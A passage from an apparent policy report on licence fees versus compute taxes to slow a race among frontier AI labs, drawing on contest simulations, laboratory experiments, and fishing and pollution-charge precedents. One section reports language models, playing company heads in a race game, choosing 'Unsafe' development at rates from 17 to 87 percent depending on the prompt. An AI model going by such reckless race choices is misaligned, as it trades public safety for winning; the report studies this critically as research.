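With three labs racing, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 25 percent. If there is no catastrophe, each lab can expect to have its business, worth B, plus a third of a prize worth 3B. After accounting for that chance and discounting, each lab's stake is worth 0.48B. If a lab that left the race would have nothing, a licence fee would have to exceed its stake to drive it out, so a lab with a $1.5 trillion stake would leave only if the fee were more than $1.5 trillion.

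However, a lab that leaves may be able to keep its existing business. The other two would then slow down, raising the chance of avoiding a catastrophe from 25 to 47 percent. The departing lab's business would be worth 0.44B, almost as much as its stake in the race. A fee of about 8 percent of the stake, or $120 billion, would be enough to make it leave.

So the fee depends mainly on what a lab can keep when it stops frontier development. Even the lower figure is about 900 times the $130 million fee in the report's first example.

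The two labs that stay would gain from their rival's departure. Each would have a stake worth 1.10B before the fee, more than twice as much as in the three-lab race. Even after paying the 0.48B fee, each would be better off than with no fee and three labs. A lab confident of staying would therefore have a commercial reason to support a very large fee.

### When each lab adds its own danger

In the baseline, two labs together pose the same hazard as three with the same research share, so when one leaves, each remaining lab accounts for half the hazard instead of a third. This helps explain why the research share falls from 50 to 11 percent.

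Gan also considers a case in which each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard at a given research share, and the hurdle is then highest with three labs. The hurdles in this table follow from the published formula. The other figures are original estimates based on published values.

| Labs | Hurdle (percent a month) | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 7.5 | About 35% | About 56% |
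| Three | 8.3 | 50% | 75% |
| Four | 8.0 | About 44% | About 83% |
| Five | 7.5 | About 35% | About 87% |

Five labs race no harder than two, but the risk is much higher with five because there are more labs. A fee that cut the number of labs from five to three would lower the risk, even though each remaining lab would race harder.

Going from three labs to two still reduces the risk by 19 points. About 15 come from having one fewer source of danger, and only about 4 from slower research. A separate simulation gives nearly the same result. When one of the three labs stays in the race but cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two slow only to 35 percent, and the risk is 57 percent.

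A small tax, with m at about 0.25 percent of the stake per month gained, would slow three labs to a research share of 35 percent, but it would leave three sources of danger instead of two. To bring the risk down to 56 percent, the tax would have to cut their research share to about 13 percent, which requires an m of about 1 percent, close to the baseline. The tax needed to match the fee's effect on risk therefore depends much less on this assumption than the fee's effect on speed does.

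### Lower risk and shorter takeoffs

Seventy-five percent is a high estimate of the risk. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites have median estimates of 5 to 10 percent, though they do not assume a full-speed takeoff. The paper therefore repeats its main results with a 25 percent risk for three racing labs. A common rule would reduce that risk to 3.8 percent.

The hurdle for three labs falls to 1.7 percent a month in this case, because a delay removes less hazard. By an original estimate, two labs would have a research share of about 12 percent and a 15 percent risk. Slowing three labs to the speed of two would require an m of about 0.2 percent, a fifth of the baseline figure.

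The fee needed to drive out a lab, by contrast, rises. Each lab's stake is three times as large as in the baseline because the lab is more likely to survive, so the fee needed to drive out a lab that would leave with nothing is also three times as large. If the lab could keep its business after leaving, the fee would have to be about 45 percent of its stake instead of 8 percent, because its departure does less to protect that business. In this model, the case for a tax over a fee is stronger when the race is less dangerous.

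The contest also explains less of the risk at this level. In the baseline, making the prize independent of speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 69 percent in the 25 percent case. If each lab already counts all the hazard that its own research adds, these shares fall to 39 and 20 percent.

A more serious problem arises when the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no value of contest sensitivity then makes three labs settle at a 50 percent research share. The same total danger is concentrated in fewer months, so each extra month spent at a given level of capability is more dangerous. With a nine-month takeoff period, the danger from these extra months offsets more than half of the benefit of extra safety knowledge. Recent forecasts have medians between 9 and 18 months, so the problem arises within the range that forecasters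 consider likely.

If the contest sensitivity stays at its baseline value, three labs race at the 95 percent limit when the takeoff period is 9 or 12 months. At the limit, a small tax may have no effect, because labs may still prefer the fastest speed. With a nine-month period, moderate speeds can be worse for a lab than either extreme, so a gradually rising tax might have no effect for some time and eventually nearly stop research. With a 36-month period, three labs choose a research share of 33 percent, and the risk is 66 percent.

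All these results assume that each lab keeps the same research share for the whole takeoff period. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change speed, and high risk rules out permanent racing. The 75 percent baseline may therefore overstate how long labs that could watch each other would keep racing and how large a charge they would need. But restraint is harder to sustain in that model when firms hide progress until release, because a firm can build a lead before its rival reacts.

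### More safety can mean faster racing

Gan also runs the simulation with higher safety shares imposed on all three labs.

| Safety share | Research share when racing | Risk when racing | Risk under the common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% (limit) | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Increasing the safety share fivefold reduces the racing risk to 53.6 percent, almost the same result as removing the third lab in the baseline. The labs race faster as their safety share rises, because they have less danger left to avoid by slowing down. In the last row, research and safety use all of the labs' compute, leaving none for customers.

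In a second set of runs, labs race faster when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk. If safety research becomes 25 percent more productive and the labs keep their research share at 50 percent, the risk falls from 75 to 63 percent. But racing labs increase their research share to 61 percent, so the risk falls only to 66 percent. If safety research becomes 50 percent more productive, the risk falls to 51 percent at the original research share but only to 59 percent when the labs race. The paper predicts the same response if the audits in the White House accord of September 2026 make safety research more productive, because the accord sets no limit on speed.

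A charge on research could preserve more of the improvement. If it kept the labs at 50 percent while safety research became 50 percent more productive, the risk would be 51 percent instead of 59. In this model, a tax can therefore make a safety requirement more effective even though it does not lead any lab to choose to do more safety research.

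## Laboratory experiments on entry, effort and unsafe racing

The models and the simulation assume that developers work out their best choices correctly and expect their rivals to do the same. Economists have tested that assumption by having people compete for money. In most of these experiments, participants buy tickets, and a participant's chance of winning equals their share of the tickets bought, as in a Tullock contest. Most participants are students playing for around $20, so the results are better evidence of how people reason about contests than of what a large company would do.

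### What entry fees do to entry and spending

In *An Experimental Analysis of Rent Seeking under Varying Competitive Conditions* (Anderson and Stafford, 2003), people chose whether to pay a fixed fee to enter a Tullock contest. As theory predicts, the fee reduced the number of entrants and the amount spent. But far fewer people entered than the theory predicted, and those who did spent more than it predicted.

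*Endogenous entry in contests* (Morgan, Orzen and Sefton, 2010) collects Anderson and Stafford's results for contests with a fixed number of players. Pairs spent almost twice the predicted amount, and groups of five spent three to three and a half times the amount predicted for them. The predicted total for a group of five is 80 percent of the prize, but with the smaller of two prizes, these groups spent nearly three times its value.

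The closest test of a licence fee is *Contests with entry fees* (Duffy, Matros and Valencia, 2022). In the experiment, 120 undergraduates competed in groups of two or three for a prize of 100 points, worth $10. Each student played six contests with different fees and received enough extra points to cover the fee, so paying it never reduced what they could bid. Students chose whether to enter and how much to bid without knowing who else had entered. The table shows the results for groups of three. The totals are this report's own calculations from the entry rates and average bids.

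| Fee | Entry rate, predicted | Entry rate, observed | Bid per entrant, predicted | Bid per entrant, observed | Total bids, predicted | Total bids, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 82% | 22 | 42 | 66 | 102 |
| 11 | 100% | 81% | 22 | 44 | 66 | 107 |
| 25 | 70% | 71% | 21 | 42 | 45 | 90 |
| 40 | 50% | 69% | 18 | 39 | 27 | 81 |
| 70 | 22% | 44% | 10 | 36 | 6 | 48 |
| 110 | 0% | 18% | 0 | 43 | 0 | 23 |

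A fee of 40 was predicted to cut total bids by 59 percent, but it cut them by only about 21 percent. More people paid the fee than predicted, and they bid more than twice the predicted amount. A fee of 110 exceeded the prize, so nobody could gain by entering, yet 18 percent did. Entry errors at the two ends of the table can only go one way, because an entry rate can't be above 100 percent or below zero. The results at fees of 40 and 70 are therefore better evidence of over-entry.

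In groups of two, more students entered than predicted at a fee of 70 (50 percent rather than 40 percent), and fewer at a fee of 40 (60 percent rather than 80 percent). They overbid at every fee.

### Why experiments find both too much entry and too little

Morgan and colleagues ran a longer experiment with 102 students in fixed groups of six. In each of 50 rounds, a student could take a guaranteed 10 points or enter a contest for a prize, which was 50 points for some groups and 200 for others. Students had 15 seconds to decide and could see how many others had already entered. Theory predicts two entrants for the small prize and four for the large one. In the second half of the experiment, the averages were 2.5 and 3.7.

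More people entered than theory predicted when it predicted few entrants, and slightly fewer entered than predicted when it predicted more. Morgan and colleagues note that other experiments on market entry have found the same tendency. If it also holds for AI developers, a fee meant to reduce a large field to a small one would remove fewer developers than theory predicts.

The two prizes can also stand in for two sizes of licence fee. A person who enters gives up the sure 10 points, which is 5 percent of the large prize and 20 percent of the small one. In theory, moving from the large prize to the small one changes entry as quadrupling a fee would. The comparison in the table is original. The table's spending figures come from the last ten rounds and cover contests with the predicted number of entrants.

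| | Entry costs 5% of the prize | Entry costs 20% of the prize | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrants, predicted | 4 | 2 | −50% |
| Entrants, observed | 3.7 | 2.5 | −32% |
| Spending per entrant, predicted | 19% of the prize | 25% of the prize | +33% |
| Spending per entrant, observed | 19% of the prize | 35% of the prize | +83% |
| Total spending, predicted | 75% of the prize | 50% of the prize | −33% |
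| Total spending, observed | 77% of the prize | 71% of the prize | −9% |

The higher entry cost kept out fewer people than predicted, and those who entered competed much harder. Some of the extra spending on the small prize may reflect how much money people had, though, because every student had 100 points to spend, which was twice the small prize but only half the large one. In Morgan and colleagues' survey of earlier experiments, the two studies that found underspending, of about 30 percent, both gave people less money than the prize was worth.

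If AI developers behaved similarly, a fee would improve safety less than the earlier calculations suggest. In the contest model with safety, a fee that cut the number of developers from five to three raised the safety share from 38.5 to 42.9 percent. If four stayed instead of the predicted three, the share would reach only 40 percent. A government could charge a higher fee, but it would have to find the right level by trial and error, because the gap between actual and predicted entry varies across experiments.

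### Who leaves when the fee rises

Students in Duffy and colleagues' experiment who entered only when it was free bid low. In groups of three, those who entered at a fee of zero but not at 11 bid an average of 21 points, half the overall average. Similarly, at a fee of 70, those who did not enter at 110 bid an average of 33 points, while those who entered at both fees bid 48.

Students also rated their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10. Those with higher ratings entered more often and bid more, and the fee reduced entry more among students who rated themselves below 6. A licence fee might therefore leave a race among the developers most willing to take risks, which would offset some of the benefit of having fewer rivals. The Tullock calculations do not include this effect because they assume identical developers.

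The form of the prize also affects who takes part. Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010), in *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, had 93 students add up sets of two-digit numbers for five minutes at a time. After two initial sessions, 69 of them could choose between earning 40 cents per correct answer and entering a four-person contest for $20. In some rounds the best performer won the full $20, and in others the contestants split it in proportion to their correct answers. Before choosing, each student saw how well the three rivals had done in an earlier round.

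Theory predicts that weaker students will avoid the winner-take-all contest but may enter the proportional one, while the strongest students will be equally willing to enter either. Cason and colleagues found that the proportional prize attracted more entrants and produced more correct answers in total. Strong rivals discouraged weaker students less than in the winner-take-all contest, and stronger students performed equally well in both. More of the weaker AI developers will therefore want to take part if customers divide their spending among several developers than if the leader takes everything, so a licence fee could exclude more of them.

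How the fee revenue is used can also affect effort. In *Enhancing Effort Supply with Prize‐Augmenting Entry Fees*, Hammond, Liu and colleagues (2019) studied a contest in which the organiser adds the entry fees to the winner's prize. Contestants know their own ability but not their rival's. In theory, the fee reduces entry but can make those who enter try harder. According to Duffy and colleagues, the laboratory version had two players and compared no fee, the fee predicted to maximise total effort, and a fee three times that size. The middle fee produced the most effort, as predicted. This supports the earlier warning about returning licence fees to the leading developer.

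A licensing system might also reveal how many developers are in the race. Duffy and colleagues describe another experiment in which announcing the number of entrants raised total spending when people gave up a lot by entering, but made no difference when they gave up little. A public register of licence holders could therefore intensify a race with a high fee.

### Evidence on the cost of effort

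A compute tax corresponds to a higher price per ticket. Anderson and Stafford varied the cost of effort by giving some contestants higher costs than others. As predicted, fewer contestants entered when costs were unequal. This fits the earlier example in which a tax per GPU-hour drew in a higher-cost developer by narrowing the cost gap, but it doesn't show what happens when everyone's costs rise together.

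Morgan and colleagues' results offer an indirect test. With a fixed number of contestants, quadrupling the ticket price should reduce each person's purchases by 75 percent, as should cutting the prize to a quarter. In contests with three entrants, average purchases were 47 percent lower for the small prize than for the large one in the first ten rounds, and 67 percent lower in the last ten. People responded less than predicted at first but came close to the prediction with practice.

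This suggests that a new compute tax might initially slow developers less than the theory predicts. But people may react differently to a higher price than to a smaller prize, and a higher price would also reduce the number of tickets they could afford. The comparison also can't be used to test whether a tax leaves entry unchanged, because a smaller prize reduces the profit from entering and a tax in a Tullock contest does not.

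Overspending may depend less than expected on how strongly spending affects the odds of winning. In *Varying the Intensity of Competition in a Multiple Prize Rent Seeking Experiment*, Anderson and Freeborn tested five levels of competition. The highest was a Tullock contest, and at lower levels a person's chance of winning depended less on what others spent. People overspent at all five levels.

### Why people enter and spend too much

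One explanation is that people enjoy winning. Morgan and colleagues cite an experiment by Roman Sheremeta in which people made an effort to win a prize worth nothing. Enjoyment of winning could explain why people entered the small-prize contests even though they earned about 5 percent less than they would have by staying out, but not why too few entered the large-prize contests, where entrants earned about 10 percent more than people who stayed out.

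Attitudes to risk explain some of the differences between people. The ratings in Duffy and colleagues' experiment are evidence of this, as is a study by Millner and Pratt included in Morgan and colleagues' survey. In that study, less risk-averse pairs spent 22.5 percent more than predicted, while more risk-averse pairs spent only 1.5 percent more. In a study by Kong, less loss-averse groups overspent by 56 percent and more loss-averse groups by 28 percent.

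But risk attitudes don't explain the whole pattern. Among people who often entered the small-prize contest, 85 percent earned less on average than the sure payment, so risk attitudes could explain their choices only if they liked risk. If such people drove the results, they should have entered nearly every time. Morgan and colleagues found values of 0.63 for the small prize and 0.72 for the large one, on a scale from 0 (everyone enters equally often) to 1 (the same people always enter). When exactly three people entered, they earned less than the sure payment with the small prize and more with the large one, whereas a taste for either risk or winning should have worked in the same direction in both.

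People might also care about beating others more than about their own earnings. In groups of six, this would raise spending by 20 percent at every prize and group size. Actual overspending ranged from 231 percent to below zero, so this explanation doesn't fit either.

Some of this behaviour is clearly due to mistakes. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, students who did better on a short reasoning test bid less, although they entered just as often. In Morgan and colleagues' small-prize contests with two entrants, overspending fell from 172 percent in the first ten rounds to 41 percent in the last ten. A model in which people choose partly at random can reproduce the number of entrants, but only with a lot of randomness. At the estimated level, a person choosing between 110 points and 100 would take the 100 about a third of the time.

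AI companies can hire analysts to avoid such mistakes, but they cannot practise the same race 50 times. The early rounds may therefore be as good a guide to their behaviour as the later ones.

### Unsafe choices in a two-company race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play the heads of two competing technology companies. They analysed the choices of 338 participants recruited online. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

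As in the contest model with safety, only the winner could suffer a setback, which here would wipe out everything they had earned in the race. A winner who had always chosen Unsafe faced a 10, 60 or 90 percent chance of a setback, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced half that risk.

These rules give a player a strong reason to match an unsafe rival. In a race of average length, nine rounds, a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe loses and earns 5.4 points. A player who also always chooses Unsafe ties and can expect to earn 6.8 points even in the version with the 90 percent risk, and 61 points with the 10 percent risk.

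After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be safer at 90 percent than at 60, and that a person's attitude to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. They added the 10 percent version later, with a different mix of nationalities, and its difference from the others was not statistically significant once they controlled for such factors.

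In the evolutionary model, where strategies that earn more become more common, raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent cuts unsafe choices from 98 to 2 percent at the main settings. A version with much more randomness fits the data better. If real developers respond to expected losses as weakly as these participants did, raising the expected losses from carelessness would improve safety less than the models predict.

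The rival's behaviour mattered more. The odds of a participant choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe as when the rival had just chosen Safe. *Humans Are More Diverse* reanalyses the same data and attributes 48 percent of the predictive weight to the rival's last move and 14 percent to the gap between the players. If developers copy each other in this way, the effect of a licence fee would depend on whether the company it removed had been behaving safely or unsafely.

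The evidence that falling behind makes people less safe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, participants who were further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). After participants had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates suggest instead that those who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. Unsafe choices also put people ahead, so it is hard to separate the effect of position from a habit of choosing Unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han describe all the findings about rivals and position as exploratory.

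### Races with three to five companies

*Humans Are More Diverse* gave the same two-company game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, the share of unsafe choices ranged from 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, compared with 56 percent for people. The paper then ran 180 races with three, four or five companies, using two small OpenAI models.

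| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% unsafe | 21.9% unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% unsafe | 84.0% unsafe |

Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of companies rose. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of having more rivals, because the payoffs in each round also changed. If every company chooses Safe, each one earns a third of a point per round with three companies, earns nothing with four, and loses a fifth of a point with five. The prompts also became longer as companies were added, and there was no matching two-company race.

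GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33 percent when it was last, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it about 85 percent of the time in any position. GPT-5-nano's pattern reversed when prompts described the company's executive as very willing to take risks. It then chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time in the lead and 50 percent in last place. The paper suggests this happened because companies that often choose Unsafe end up in the lead.

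Across the models tested, changing the prompt's description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. Because the results depend so heavily on the prompt, these races are poor evidence of how companies would respond to fewer rivals. Models may also fail to follow the game. In a separate check, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent.

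### An experiment that would compare the two charges

None of these experiments let participants choose entry, effort and safety together. The contest experiments let people decide whether to enter and how much to spend, but gave them no choice about safety. Players in the AI race games chose between safe and unsafe development but could not stay out or buy more compute.

An experiment could combine all three by using the earlier contest model with safety. In each group of eight, people would first choose between a small sure payment and entering a race for 100 points. Those who entered would learn how many rivals they had, buy units of compute, and divide them between speed and safety. The model's rules would determine who won and whether the winner kept the prize.

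With a sure payment of 2 points, theory predicts five entrants and a safety share of 38.5 percent. A fee of 10 points should leave two entrants and raise the share to 50 percent. A 40 percent tax on compute should reduce total compute as much as the fee would, without changing the number of entrants or the safety share. The experiment would need high stakes and many rounds, because a sixth entrant would expect to lose only 0.3 of a point, which people might not notice.

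A fourth treatment should assign two people at random to compete without a fee. If they chose more safety than the two who paid a fee and remained, the fee would be selecting less careful people. Researchers could then repeat the whole experiment with a disaster that also took points from those who stayed out.

If the average safety share varied between groups with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, detecting a rise from 38.5 to 50 percent would take about 12 groups per treatment, or 384 people across all four treatments. A smaller fee that left three entrants should raise the share by only 4.4 points, and detecting that would take about 80 groups per treatment.

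## Evidence from fishing, pollution and drug manufacturing

Laboratory contests last minutes and involve small sums. In fishing, pollution control and drug manufacturing, governments have limited entry or charged for intensity for years at a time, and the affected businesses' livelihoods were at stake.

### Fewer boats with more fishing power

When a government caps the total catch and lets boats compete for it, fishing works much like a Tullock contest. A bigger engine helps one boat take fish that others would have caught, without increasing the total catch.

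In 1969, Canada began limiting entry to British Columbia's salmon fishery under the Davis Plan. The government froze the number of licensed boats and later bought some to retire them. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *A History of Pacific Fisheries Policy* describes the fishery as the first major one in the world to limit entry.

The economist Peter Pearse reviewed the results for a royal commission in 1982. According to the commission's report, the number of boats landing salmon fell 23 percent, from 6,104 in 1969 to 4,707 in 1980. Over roughly the same period, the fleet's fishing capacity doubled or perhaps trebled, so the average boat had about 2.6 to 3.9 times as much capacity as before.

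In the first two years, owners replaced 76 boats with 76 new ones. According to the department's history, the boats' combined carrying capacity rose from 186 tons to 596, and their value from $174,000 to $1.77 million. In 1970 the government ruled that a new boat could have no more tonnage than the one it replaced, and it later limited length too. Designers then fitted larger holds into the same official tonnage, and owners spent more on gear and other improvements that the rules didn't cover. Some combined the licences of several small boats into one for a large seiner, which encircles fish with a net. Economists call this kind of investment capital stuffing.

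This growth had other causes besides the licence limit. Salmon prices rose steeply in the 1970s, and the federal government gave Pacific fishers $133 million in assistance between 1974 and 1981, some of it for buying and rebuilding boats. According to the department's history, it is highly likely that capacity would have grown even more without the plan. The salmon case shows that a limit on numbers can fail to hold down total capacity, but it doesn't show how much the remaining boats expanded because others had left.

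A licence to train frontier models would leave the same gap, because it doesn't limit the size of a developer's data centres. In the first Tullock example, a fee that cut the number of developers from seven to four led each of the four to buy 53 percent more compute. The consequences could be worse than in fishing, because extra compute produces more capable systems, which may be more dangerous. Extra capacity in the salmon fleet was mostly wasted, since the boats were chasing the same fish. Pearse thought a fleet half the size could have taken the same catch at half the cost.

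Salmon fishing also suggests how developers could get around a compute tax. Under the tonnage rule, a fisher who wanted a bigger boat had to buy licensed tonnage from someone else, at least until the government banned combining licences. The price rose from about $250 a ton in 1972 to roughly $7,000 in 1974, so the rule worked somewhat like a charge on size. Fishers still added fishing power in other ways, and Pearse concluded that a government could not practically restrict engines, electronics, nets, crews and everything else at once. Better algorithms could weaken a compute tax in the same way. The size of the effect would depend on how well algorithms can replace compute, whereas tonnage was only a loose measure of a boat's fishing power from the start.

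### Entry fees and the rush to qualify

The salmon plan fixed the number of boats directly, but in 1974 the Canadian government tried to discourage entry to another British Columbia fishery, for herring roe, by charging an annual fee. A seine licence cost $2,000 and a gillnet licence cost $200, although Indigenous fishers paid $10 for either. The government wanted to issue 150 seine licences and 450 gillnet licences, but it issued 270 and 1,400.

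The fees were less than 1 percent of what the average boat grossed in 1979, a record year, when seiners averaged about $268,000 and gillnetters about $50,000. Anyone could get a licence in 1974, but the government intended to restrict the fishery to those who did, so someone unsure about fishing for herring had a reason to pay $200 to keep the option open. People who had already fished for roe herring could take a second licence, and nearly all of them did.

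Owners of scallop boats off the north-eastern United States rushed to qualify in the same way. *A Safer Catch?* (Pfeiffer, Petesch and Vasan, 2022) reports that the number of boats in the open part of the fishery rose from 240 in 2002 to nearly 600 in 2006, as owners tried to build a record of catches before the government restricted access. Regulators set a cut-off date that disqualified most of the latecomers.

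An AI licensing scheme could cause a similar rush if developers expected licences to become scarce. A government could prevent this by charging the same fee to early and late entrants, or by announcing a cut-off date that had already passed. The herring case also supports the earlier finding that a fee keeps many people out only if it is large relative to the prize.

Pearse objected instead that flat fees fall most heavily on those who catch the fewest fish. The commission recommended a uniform annual fee of $50 per boat, to cover administration, and royalties of 5 to 10 percent of the value of the catch. A royalty makes every form of fishing power less profitable, so an owner can't avoid it by buying a better net instead of a longer boat.

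The equivalent for AI would be a charge on what a developer earns from leading. In the first Tullock example, taking 10 percent of the prize would reduce the number of developers from seven to six and total compute from 85.7 to 75. With total compute at the same level, the licence fee left four developers and the compute tax left seven, so a charge on the prize falls between the two. It also applies to gains from better algorithms, which a compute tax misses. But the government collects it only after someone has won, and some benefits of leading may never appear as income.

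### Quotas and dangerous weather

Fishing also provides evidence on safety. Crews that compete for a shared catch have a reason to go out in storms, because others may catch the fish first if they wait. NOAA Fisheries' *Dangerous Fishing May Be Endangered* (2016) reports that severe weather contributed to about four in five fatal fishing vessel accidents on the US West Coast from 2000 to 2009.

Regulators of the West Coast fishery for sablefish, a deep-water fish, first tried limiting licences. From 1994, boats using pots or longlines needed one of about 240 permits. Boats still raced each other for fish, and from 1995 to 2000 regulators had to close the main season after five to ten days to stay within the catch limit. In 2001 they gave each boat an individual quota, a set share of the total catch. The season eventually grew to seven months.

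A quota removes the reason to race, because other boats can no longer take the fish that a quota holder leaves for a calmer day. Unlike a fee or a tax, it doesn't charge a boat for taking part or for each hour at sea.

Pfeiffer and Gratz (2016), in *The effect of rights-based fisheries management on risk taking and fishing safety*, found that the average annual rate of fishing on high-wind days fell by 79 percent after the change. According to the broadcaster KQED, the study combined fishing records with National Weather Service data. NOAA Fisheries adds that the rate of safety incidents reported by the Coast Guard fell by 87 percent.

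Pfeiffer and colleagues later extended the work to eight US fisheries that had adopted quotas. Where they could, they compared each fleet with a similar one whose rules had changed little, which helps separate the effect of quotas from trends that affected both. The table shows their main results. Red snapper and grouper-tilefish share a row because many Gulf boats catch both.

| Fishery | Days open per year, before and after | Boats, before and after | Change in rate of high-wind trips |
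|---|---|---|---|
| Sablefish | 8 → 214 | 152 → 91 | About −40% |
| Alaska snow and tanner crab | 16 → 229 | 188 → 72 | About −44%, no comparison fleet |
| Alaska red king crab | 4.5 → 93 | 243 → 70 | No significant change, no comparison fleet |
| Gulf of Mexico reef fish | 99 → 365 (red snapper) | 240 → 232 (red snapper) | About −35% |
| Atlantic scallops | 365 → 365 | 285 → 128 | About −24% |
| Pacific whiting | 161 → 199 | 34 → 23 | No significant change |
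| West Coast groundfish trawl | 365 → 365 | 114 → 77 | More than +50% |

The estimate for sablefish is about half the size of the one in the 2016 study, but still large. An earlier change in the same fishery gives similar evidence. In the last few years before full quotas, regulators followed the short main season with a "mop-up" season in which each boat had its own small allocation. The rate of high-wind trips was about 70 percent lower in the mop-up seasons, although many of the same boats had raced for fish earlier in the year.

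Quotas helped most where boats had been racing hardest. In the groundfish fishery, limits on each boat's catch over two months had already spread fishing through the year. With quotas, crews there could catch their fish in fewer days, and went out in high winds more often. Pfeiffer and colleagues are somewhat cautious about this result because the comparison fleets had been following different trends. King crab and whiting crews still had a reason to hurry under quotas because they wanted to move on to other fisheries.

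The number of boats also fell in every fishery in the table, so some of the improvement could have come from reckless skippers leaving. In most of the fisheries, however, Pfeiffer and colleagues found similar results when they looked only at boats that fished both before and after the change, which means the skippers who stayed had changed their behaviour.

The scallop fishery is the closest example of a race that continued with fewer competitors. In 2008 regulators excluded boats that did not qualify for future individual quotas, and the remaining boats competed for two years under a shared quarterly catch limit. Pfeiffer and colleagues estimated the extra expected revenue needed to make a boat as likely to start a trip on a windy day as on a calm one. This amount fell from about $2,300 to $1,500 during those two years, then rose to $6,000 under individual quotas. Among boats that qualified,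 the share of trips on windy days did not change significantly until individual quotas began.

This suggests that having fewer rivals does little for safety if those that remain still have to race, but the evidence is not strong. The best estimate for the two-year period was an 18 percent fall in high-wind trips, not far from the 24 percent fall under quotas, but it was too imprecise to rule out no change. The new quarterly limits also gave crews a reason to hurry, which may have hidden a safety benefit from having fewer boats.

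The general lesson for AI is that people who work under competitive pressure may take more care when the pressure eases, even if nobody pays them to. Three differences make the effect likely to be smaller for AI developers than for fishing crews:

- A season's catch consists of many small prizes that regulators can divide in advance, and there is another catch the next year. If the main prize in AI is a single lasting lead, a government can't hand out shares of it in the same way. It could limit each developer's compute, but the developers would still compete to be first, and, as Spulber found for pollution, limits on each firm can attract newcomers unless the total is fixed too.
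- The people most at risk in a storm are on the boat. A skipper who no longer has to race has every reason to stay in port, whereas most of the harm from an AI disaster would fall on people outside the company.
- Wind speed is easy to measure, and storms come every year. Skippers know when they are taking a risk, and researchers can count how often they take it. A developer may not know how dangerous its system is, and a disaster might happen only once.

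### A charge on each kilogram of pollution

Sweden has charged large combustion plants for their emissions of nitrogen oxides since 1992. The charge applies to boilers, engines and gas turbines that produce at least 25 gigawatt-hours of useful energy a year, and since 2008 the rate has been 50 kronor (SEK) per kilogram, according to the IEA's *Nitrogen Oxides (NOx) Charge*. It is a charge on intensity, since what a plant owes rises in proportion to its emissions.

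The government returns the money to the plants in proportion to the energy they produce. Suppose two plants each produce 100 gigawatt-hours a year, and one emits 40,000 kilograms of nitrogen oxides and the other 20,000. They owe SEK 2 million and SEK 1 million. They produce equal amounts of energy, so each gets back half of the total, or SEK 1.5 million. The dirtier plant loses SEK 0.5 million and the cleaner one gains the same amount. An average plant pays nothing overall, so the charge should have little effect on how many plants operate.

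OECD's *Innovation Effects of the Swedish NOx Charge* calls the charge very effective at reducing emissions per unit of energy, and attributes the strong incentive to cut emissions to the high rate and compulsory continuous monitoring. Plants also have a reason to measure accurately, because Swedish law applies a fixed, assumed emissions rate to any plant that doesn't. The charge covers only large plants because monitoring is expensive.

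In a master's thesis, *Emission efficiency and the Swedish charge and refund system for nitrogen oxides*, Larsson (2015) used data on firms from 1992 to 2013 to test how much the level of the charge affected emissions. Emissions per unit of energy were lower when the inflation-adjusted charge was higher, and also after the 2008 increase. Both effects were statistically significant for all sectors combined and for the wood industry on its own. The results suggest that firms responded to the charge. But every covered plant faces the same rate at any given time, so it is hard to separate the effect of a higher rate from the effects of other changes in the same years, such as better equipment.

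The refund may partly explain the high rate. *Refunded emission payments theory, distribution of costs, and Swedish experience of NOx abatement* (Sterner and Höglund Isaksson, 2006) argues that returning the money reduces polluters' opposition and makes it politically easier to set a charge high enough to have a real effect. A government that wanted a large compute tax might be tempted to copy the refund.

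In an AI race, however, a refund could attract more developers, because it would return part of their spending as profit. In the contest model with safety, a 13.7 percent compute tax left five developers in the race, but seven would enter if the government returned the revenue in equal shares. Each would lower its safety share from 38.5 to 36.8 percent, and the chance that the winner's system is safe would fall slightly, from 62.0 to 60.7 percent.

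Refunds also work less well when there are few firms. A plant that cuts its emissions by a kilogram saves SEK 50 but also shrinks the fund that pays its refund. If it produces 1 percent of the energy, it loses half a krona of its refund and keeps nearly all of the saving. A developer that received 40 percent of all refunds would keep only 60 percent of what it saved in tax by using less compute. The government could avoid both problems by spending the tax revenue on something else.

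The Swedish case is good evidence that firms respond to a charge on measured harm, but weaker evidence for taxing compute. Sweden charges for the pollutant itself, so a plant can reduce its bill by burning fuel more cleanly. A compute tax is a substitute for charging for a danger that nobody can measure directly, and developers can't reduce what they owe by being more careful. Swedish plants also gain little from being a month ahead of each other, so their response is a poor guide to how developers would react to a charge when a large prize depended on speed.

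### Flat fees on drug factories

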